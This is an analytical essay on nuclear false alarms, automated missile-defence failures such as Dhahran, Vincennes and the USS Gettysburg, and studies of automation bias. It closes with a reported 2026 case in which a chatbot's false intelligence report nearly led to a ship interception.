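Petrov could not have started a war by himself. If he had reported the warning as real, it would have gone to his superiors and the General Staff, and perhaps to the Soviet leadership. Soviet radars should have detected any real missiles well before impact, so leaders who waited for radar confirmation would have learned that nothing was coming. They had little need to hurry, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. The larger danger was that the leadership would have put its forces on alert in a very tense month and that the United States would have responded. Petrov spared both countries that risk,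 which is a considerable achievement even if he did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it correctly, but it climbed like a missile from an American submarine. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), a reprint of Kimball's article, describes the launch as looking like the first phase of a US attack. The Russians feared that a single warhead might explode high above their country and blind its radars before a larger attack.

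Russia's false alarm in 1995 came from a failed message rather than a faulty sensor. Norway had announced its rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. By then the alarm had gone higher than any of the American ones, and President Yeltsin said it had led him to activate his portable nuclear command system. His statement is the main evidence for this, and no Russian record comparable to the American memos of 1980 is public. The warning reached the president even though relations with the United States were fairly good, which should have made an attack seem unlikely.

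### A person sends the alert: Hawaii, 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". No sensor had detected a missile. An investigation by the US Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had begun an unannounced drill at a change of shift. He played a recording that included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer believed the threat was real, sent the public alert and clicked through the software's confirmation prompt. Colleagues who had heard the same recording understood that it was a drill.

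State officials learned within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency had no message ready to cancel the warning, and it did not send a correction to people's phones until 38 minutes after the alert. The alert went to the public, not to anyone who could fire a nuclear weapon.

The officer in Hawaii had no doubts, unlike the officers in the other five cases, whose doubts help to explain why the alarm stopped. North Korea had tested long-range missiles the year before, so an attack on Hawaii did not seem absurd. His mistake counts against the idea that people naturally hesitate when told of an attack, although he was only sending people to shelter, not retaliating. If the software had required a second person's approval, that person would probably have stopped him, since his colleagues knew it was a drill.

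### What gave the alarms away

| Ground for doubt | Alarms | Could software have used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other sensors showed no missiles | 1979, 1980, and 1983 in some accounts | Yes, if it received their data directly |
| The numbers changed at random or differed between command posts | 1980 | Yes |
| The missile was heading somewhere else | March 1980, 1995 | Yes |
| The equipment was new or known to be faulty | 6 June 1980, 1983 | Partly, from records of past faults |
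| There were too few missiles for a first strike | 1983 | Only if someone had written the rule |
| An attack made no political sense | 1960, in popular accounts | Only with a person's estimate of the political situation |

Software could have used most of these grounds. The check that did most to end the alarms of 1979 and 1980 was a comparison between two sources of data, which requires no understanding of war and which a computer could make faster than a duty officer. SAC made this comparison a rule after June 1980. Until then, the duty officer had to alert the crews after any sign of attack. Under the new rule, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting them, under most conditions.

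People were useful because they could look for a fault that no engineer had anticipated. SAC's officers phoned NORAD to ask what it could see. After each alarm, engineers changed the equipment or code to stop the same fault from recurring. They moved testing to a separate site, changed the format of the line-check messages, and gave NORAD a screen that showed what it was sending. These changes don't protect against new faults. The GAO accepted that nobody could build a system to cover all exceptions, and Brown told Carter to expect another false alarm from an unrelated malfunction.

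Several of the reasons for doubting the alarms came from experience with the equipment, such as distrust of a new satellite system or the sense that a screen was showing random numbers. None came from experience of nuclear war. Kahneman and Klein would expect crews to have this kind of skill in judging their equipment.

Recognising a false alarm also depends on crews understanding the equipment. Podvig asks readers to imagine the events of June 1980 with an AI's assessment on the screen in place of a row of numbers. A well-presented assessment might not look like a fault the way an obviously random number does. Phoning NORAD would not help much either if the people there did not know how the program had produced the assessment.

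Petrov's argument that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles was the one most clearly about war rather than equipment, and it depended on a theory that could be wrong. In 1983 the small number of missiles reassured him, while in 1995 a single rocket alarmed the Russian command because it might have been the start of a larger attack. Both readings were reasonable. Writing Petrov's rule into the software would make it less prone to false alarms like his, but would also give an attacker a reason to begin with a few missiles.

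### What the record leaves out

Because every known alarm was false, good judgement and a habit of disbelief led to the same results, and the record can't easily show which was at work. Petrov thought an attack was as likely as not when he reported a false alarm, and his decision looks wise only because no missiles arrived.

The record gives some evidence about how people treat false alarms. In the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, none of about 3,850 display conferences led to a conference with the president. If all those alarms had been equally dangerous, the chance of any one reaching the president was probably below 1 in 1,000. But most were routine. Only four computer errors are known from that period, and with so few cases, the chance of such an error reaching the president could be as high as 53 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The record contains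 no true warnings, so it gives no evidence of how often people would believe one.

Two official documents from 1980 acknowledge part of this problem. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first fed stray data into the system.

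SAC's behaviour on 6 June is slightly reassuring. Crews started their engines again three days after a false alarm because the rules required it, whether or not anyone believed the warning. Such rules can protect against crews dismissing a warning only when the required step does little harm and can be reversed. A rule that required retaliation whether or not anyone believed the warning would amount to an automatic retaliation system operated by people.

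The public record is incomplete because of secrecy. The public did not know about the brief alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive described a declassified memo about it in 2012. False warnings during the Cuban Missile Crisis, some of them involving NORAD, also stayed almost unknown for many years. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. No other nuclear state has published counts like those of Hart and Goldwater. Governments may be more willing to release cases that ended quickly, which would make crews look better than they are. The press may also prefer to report the more frightening cases.

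None of the six alarms happened at the height of a crisis. Relations were very bad in 1983, but the two governments were not in a confrontation like that of 1962. Sagan, whose work supports normal accident theory, argues that officers in 1979 or 1980 might have gone further if tension had been higher or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false displays.

The evidence behind a true warning would also be different. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had good reasons to doubt the alarms, and further checks gave them more. In a real attack, satellites would show launches, radars would confirm them, and NORAD would tell SAC that it could see the missiles too. People would then have to decide whether a government had really begun a nuclear war and how to respond, which the crews who rejected the false alarms never had to do.

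## What missile defence in combat and in tests shows

The record of crews who defend against conventional missiles shows how people and software perform together when an attack is real. These crews have judged hundreds of true warnings. They have stopped many missiles and missed others, and some crews have shot down friendly aircraft.

### Who fires

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with such systems. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave the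 go-ahead, Safeguard's computer would have run most of the battle by itself.

Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear battle at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where software is more likely to misidentify something. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because incoming ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in every step.

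Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives the crew more choice. Scharre described four settings in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In manual mode, people control each engagement most directly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer does part of the work, such as calculating how to hit the target. Auto SM automates more of it, but a person must still fire. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at anything that matches rules the crew has set, unless someone stops it.

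In any mode, software has usually classified the object before anyone decides whether to shoot. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers display their results to the crew as icons on a screen.

### The clock at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery meant to intercept it did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

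When the radar first detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then searched only the range gate, a small region around that point. Finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. Cutting the number off there made it too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count had reached 3.6 million, so the error was

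3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which assumes a Scud travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. At the lower speed GAO gives elsewhere in its report, the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift was more than enough to make the system lose its target, which happened once the gate had moved about 137 metres, after some 20 hours of continuous running.

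The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that the slow clock mattered because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. The prediction depends on the difference between two times, so the same error in both would nearly have cancelled. Instead, one of the times was almost right while the other was wrong.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of operation. Officials wrote a correction but assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day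 after the attack.

The Israelis had found the problem because they had attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had recorders but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

A human in the loop could not have helped at Dhahran, because the system never gave the crew a target to approve. Programmers modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Parnas said a nuclear attack would leave no time for this kind of repair.

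### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

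On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile designed to home in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The Register (2004) reports that the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered a coded radio signal to show that the aircraft was friendly, had failed. It also quotes a British finding that the American troops were inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

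Commanders responded by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

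The safeguard gave a person the final say over the shot but did not make clear that the order amounted to permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the evidence looked much clearer to investigators than it had at the time.

Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and Patriot units shot down two of them, or one for roughly every 20,000 flights. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects the units engaged as missiles. A very low error rate still produced a high share of wrong shots because the base rate of enemy missiles was so low, with over 4,000 friendly flights for each one.

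The Defense Science Board identified three main weaknesses. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft. Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, and crews had learned to trust the software. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

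The Board recommended giving operators more control, but this can weaken the defence against missiles. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is coming. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the rule did no harm.

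Hawley considers automatic fire necessary when many missiles arrive at once, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a failure. But he objects to the belief that a person at the console is enough. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He wrote in 2017 that the Army had improved its training, but that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when crews met something unfamiliar.

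### Vincennes and Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. Crew members reported that the aircraft was sending a military identification code and descending towards the ship. The captain had only a few minutes to decide, got no answer to radio warnings, and approved the shot.

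The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's recordings that Aegis had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. An operator had left the device that reads the codes pointing at the airport, so the military code probably came from another aircraft. Investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the rest of the data.

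The design of the Aegis system was partly at fault. Its displays gave altitude as a number, so a busy operator had to compare readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a Navy jet. Later analysts suggested that someone who asked about the old number might have been given the jet's altitude instead of the airliner's.

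In December 2024, both the equipment and the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made errors. The ship shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and fired at another. It had misidentified the first jet as a cruise missile from the Houthis, who had attacked the ships that night. The jet's two crew members ejected safely. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

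The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what the Navy's investigators found. The identification system was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

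The investigators still called the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they considered the accident entirely avoidable. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) also attributes the accident to a "lack of forceful backup", meaning others on the ship did too little to challenge a mistake.

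The captain of each ship approved the shots, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented either accident. An automatic check that blocked shots at climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved the airliner, although an attacker could learn to imitate such an aircraft. On the Gettysburg, the same kind of check would have relied on the faulty identification system. People who knew the flight plan should have been able to recognise a friendly jet on its normal approach to the carrier, but the Gettysburg's crew had not taken part in planning that day's mission.

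### Israel, Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran

Defenders' first claims of success are often too high. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had stopped 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later lowered its estimate, and in a separate review GAO found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. A flash in the sky can look like a hit even when the warhead carries on to the ground, so some of the quick feedback that crews get in combat is wrong.

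Later figures need the same caution.

| Attack | Missiles fired | Defender's claim | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Ukraine, February 2022 to August 2024 | 9,590 missiles of all kinds | 2,429 shot down (25%) | Many areas had no defence against ballistic missiles |
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | Over 100 ballistic missiles, plus drones and cruise missiles | 99% of everything intercepted | US officials said about half the ballistic missiles failed by themselves |
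| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | About 200 ballistic missiles | Most intercepted | Images showed at least 20 hits on one air base |
| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | About 550 ballistic missiles | About 86% intercepted | Censorship limited reporting of hits on military bases |
| Iran on Israel, 28 February to 22 March 2026 | Over 400 ballistic missiles | About 92% intercepted | The military's own figure, with no published method |

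In Ukraine, the defenders' success varied with what the attacker did. Ukrainian crews with about ten weeks of American training on Patriot shot down a Kinzhal, one of Russia's fastest missiles, in May 2023. But the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, calculated that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August 2025 to 6 per cent in September. Ukrainian and Western officials said Russia had modified its missiles to swerve or dive steeply near the end of their flight. Parnas had feared surprises like these changes, but in Ukraine the engineers at least had time to respond.

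The Israeli claim for 2026 comes from a military spokesman quoted in Kurdistan24's *Israel Says Iran Fired 400 Missiles, With 92% Intercepted*. If 92 per cent of 400 missiles were intercepted, about 32 were not, yet the military counted only four direct hits. Some of the others may have been heading for open ground, which Israel often leaves undefended to save interceptors. It is also unclear how the military counted missiles with cluster warheads. Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* explains that these warheads scatter small bombs just under ten kilometres up, after which the lower layers of the defence seem to be much less effective. The defence therefore depends on hitting the missile before that point, which leaves less time to decide.

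Two of the four direct hits came on the same evening, in the neighbouring towns of Dimona and Arad, and injured more than 100 people. A senior air force officer, cited in Haqqin.az's *Израиль бьет рекорды по перехвату ракет*, said that the two failures had different causes and did not indicate a systemic fault. That is plausible. If 400 missiles came in 40 groups of ten, and each missile had an independent 1 per cent chance of a direct hit, the chance of at least one group producing two or more hits would be about 16 per cent. But the officer was speaking shortly after the attack, and a shared fault could also have caused both hits.

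The same officer credited the human operator with getting the most out of the equipment. None of these totals separates shots that a person approved from shots that software fired, so they can't show which did better.

American and allied forces fought a larger defensive battle elsewhere in the region. JNS's *Iran war cost $33 billion as of late June* reports an inspector general's count of more than 7,500 intercepted Iranian missile and drone attacks, excluding those against Israel. The success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches, but some attacks clearly got through. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists reports of five tanker aircraft damaged at a Saudi base in March and eight F-15s lightly damaged at a Jordanian base in September.

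The war also made wasting interceptors a more serious problem. According to CBS News' *Defense Department's inspector says U.S. is facing munition shortfall*, the newest Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, and its manufacturer makes 750 a year. If each of the 7,500 interceptions had used one, they would have used up ten years' production. Cheaper weapons can stop drones, so the number used was surely much lower, but the inspector general still found "strategic inventory shortfalls". Firing at a doubtful track becomes harder to justify as a war goes on and stocks shrink.

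CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the war's second night, Washington time, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. CENTCOM's statement, which JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* quotes more fully, doesn't name the weapon or say whether software played a part. The case therefore confirms that defenders still mistake friends for enemies in a crowded sky, but it isn't evidence about automation.

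### Tests against intercontinental missiles

The United States has a separate defence against intercontinental missiles, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It has never been used against a real attack. Between October 1999 and December 2023 the Pentagon held 21 intercept tests, and the interceptor hit its target in 12 of them (57 per cent). One of the other nine failed because the target missile did not fly properly. The four most recent tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023, all succeeded.

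That improvement may be real, but four successes are a small sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, they are consistent with a true success rate as low as 47 per cent.

The tests have become more realistic over time. In early tests, the mock warhead carried a beacon that helped the defence track it. In 2017 the defence was first tested against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. In 2019 it first fired two interceptors at one target, and the second struck a piece of debris left by the first. But no test has involved several attacking missiles at once. The testers also choose the target's flight path and set the launch window in advance, partly for safety. The Pentagon's testing office has credited the system only with the ability to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

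With a 55 per cent chance for each interceptor, close to the test record, and independent misses, the chance that at least one of four hits a warhead is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96 per cent.

A shared fault reduces this gain. Let *s* be the chance of a fault that makes all of them miss, and keep each interceptor's overall chance of hitting, *h*, at 55 per cent. The chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is then

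(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *h*/(1 − *s*))^*n*].

| Chance of a shared fault (*s*) | Chance that at least one of four interceptors hits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 45% | 55% |

In the last row every miss has a shared cause, so firing four interceptors is no better than firing one. The single-shot success rate is the same in every row, so no one can tell from tests of single interceptors which row applies.

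Some interceptors have had the same fault. In December 2010 an interceptor missed its target because vibration disturbed its guidance system. The Missile Defense Agency had already installed the same kind of kill vehicle, the part that rams the warhead, on some of the interceptors in its silos. Four of those fired at one warhead could all have missed for the same reason. A redesigned kill vehicle hit its target in 2014.

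### From conventional missiles to nuclear ones

Experience with conventional missiles improves technical judgement in ways that would still be useful in a nuclear attack. Crews learn how their sensors behave when many objects are in the air, how quickly they can act, and when to distrust the software. Commanders learn that an automatic launcher can respond to an order in a way that the person who gave it did not intend. Engineers find faults that years of peacetime use had not revealed, such as the clock error at Dhahran.

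Experience from combat and tests is a weaker guide to how missile defences would perform once nuclear weapons start exploding. In July 1962 the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in space disabled several satellites. Explosions at high altitude can also blind radars for a time. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and in space in 1963, so nobody has operated a modern defence under those conditions. Engineers can expose parts to radiation in a laboratory, but they can't reproduce the effect on a whole network of radars, satellites and crews.

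Crews also have no experience of a large nuclear raid with decoys. Iran fired hundreds of missiles, but mostly over days or weeks and at much shorter range. An intercontinental attack could bring hundreds of warheads and decoys within minutes. At four per warhead, the 44 American interceptors would run out after engaging 11 warheads, even if the software never mistook a decoy for a warhead.

A success rate that is excellent against conventional missiles could be disastrously low against nuclear ones. If a defence stopped 92 per cent of warheads, and its failures were independent, there would be a 57 per cent chance that at least one of ten would get through. The missiles that got through to Dimona and Arad in March 2026 wrecked buildings and injured many people, whereas a single nuclear warhead could destroy most of a city.

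## Whether people check what a machine tells them

A person who must approve an action guards against a machine's mistakes only if they sometimes overrule it for good reason. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg approved the shots that hit the wrong aircraft, so requiring approval can do very little on its own to prevent mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on how often people check a machine's output, and some recent ones involve soldiers or AI.

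Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without checking other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when a warning officer passes on a false alarm without looking at the sensor data. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came, as when an officer misses a real missile because the software filtered it out.

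People can also distrust a machine that is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Some researchers count the Vincennes shootdown as an example because Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. However, the crew seem to have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

### Students and pilots in simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. The students had to keep a target on course while watching gauges for signs of trouble. Half also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

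The aid failed to report a few events, although students had the correct information in front of them. Students with the aid caught 59 per cent of these events, while students without it caught 97 per cent. At other times the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes as students, who may be careless because nothing is at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false warning of an engine fire while the other instruments read normally. Every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A warning officer with the same kind of false memory could sincerely tell a conference call that a second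 source had confirmed an attack.

### What knowledge of AI does to trust

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its suggestion was right.

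People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know.

A short course on AI might therefore make a crew trust it too much, although the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned. Familiarity with AI and experience of using it also made up four-fifths of the study's score for background. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions that tested their knowledge, so the curve is weak evidence about people who understand how AI works.

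In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Civilians, surveyed in 2022 | Cadets, surveyed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
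| Share who think AI is more accurate than humans, minus share who disagree | +27 points | −7 points |
| Chance of following an AI's wrong advice in an easy round, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18% | 8% |
| Answers changed for a "thoroughly tested" adviser, compared with one "still in testing" | About as often | 1.8 times as often |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain this, but say that they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain it. The cadets were all American and took the test three years after the civilians, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The civilians did barely better than guessing even when practising, and someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted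 for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI had no clear effect of its own, which counts against the idea that AI training made the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so about 524 easy rounds should have included an AI. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

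If the cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, about 200 of their 229 supposed rejections came from cadets who had nothing to correct. That would leave about 60 rounds in which a cadet was wrong and the AI was right, and the cadet refused to change in half of them. The same rough calculation gives a refusal rate of about 80 per cent for the civilians. Distrust of good advice would still be common, but the cadets may have been better than the civilians at accepting it.

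The cadets will be officers but are not yet experts, so a study of doctors is a useful test of trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, while the doctors who received only sound advice scored about 85 per cent. All 44 had taken a course in AI, which evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice.

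None of these people had to judge a missile warning. The aircraft test also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after a prompt. This is a serious gap for early warning, since an attack that software wrongly filters out would produce no prompt.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The adviser in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, so it did no better than chance. A military would install only a system that was nearly always right, and such a system is harder for a person to check.

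Let *e* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* the chance that the person catches a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that the person overrules a right one. With the person checking, the share of wrong answers is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The person reduces the number of errors only if

*c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

Suppose a person catches 80 per cent of a machine's errors. If the machine is wrong once in ten answers, the person reduces the total number of errors as long as they overrule fewer than about 9 per cent of its right answers. If it is wrong once in 1,000, they must overrule fewer than about one in 1,250 of its right answers, which hardly anyone is disciplined enough to do.

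This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A person who often rejected true warnings could still be worth having for deciding whether to retaliate, but not at a missile defence battery.

Checking also takes time. If each check takes two minutes and the machine is wrong once in 1,000 answers, a person will spend about 33 hours checking for every error they could find. Someone who stops checking after months of this has correctly learned that the machine is reliable in ordinary conditions.

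In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 24 volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when it varied. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made "significantly more" errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

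People are also more likely to miss rare things, even when they are looking for them, because people who seldom find anything learn to give up sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

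Nuclear warning crews learn to doubt alarms because of the long run of false ones. They also learn to trust the system when it reports nothing, because there has never been an attack for it to miss. Software that removes most false tracks would weaken their doubt about alarms, since they would see fewer false reports and have more reason to believe the reports that got through.

### The Chinese ship and the school in Minab

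A case from the 2026 war with Iran shows how an AI's mistake can get past several people. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, then called the operation off when officials found the report was wrong.

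According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials discovered this only when they looked more closely, shortly before a US military operation against the ship was due to begin.

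CNN relied on anonymous sources, and its claims have different amounts of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| AI tools had made similar errors elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
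| Younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny | Several sources |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one | Unclear |

No public evidence independently confirms the account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that Central Command did not comment either. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relied on press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. The claim that the planned operation "almost started a war" is one person's opinion, and China might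 have responded to a boarding with a protest instead.

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias, though he adds that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. If CNN's account is right, the label fits the analyst fairly well. It fits the officials who prepared the operation less well, because they trusted what looked like a colleague's work and seem to have learned only later that a chatbot was involved.

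Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. The chatbot's use of both public and secret intelligence may have made this worse, because a reader could have thought the two agreed when the agreement might have existed only in the chatbot's answer.

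Somebody did eventually check, which supports keeping people involved. But they had far longer than a warning crew's three minutes, and aircraft were already in the air when they caught the mistake. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports officials' complaint that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what these tools produce. Without one, who checks the output again, and when, may depend on luck.

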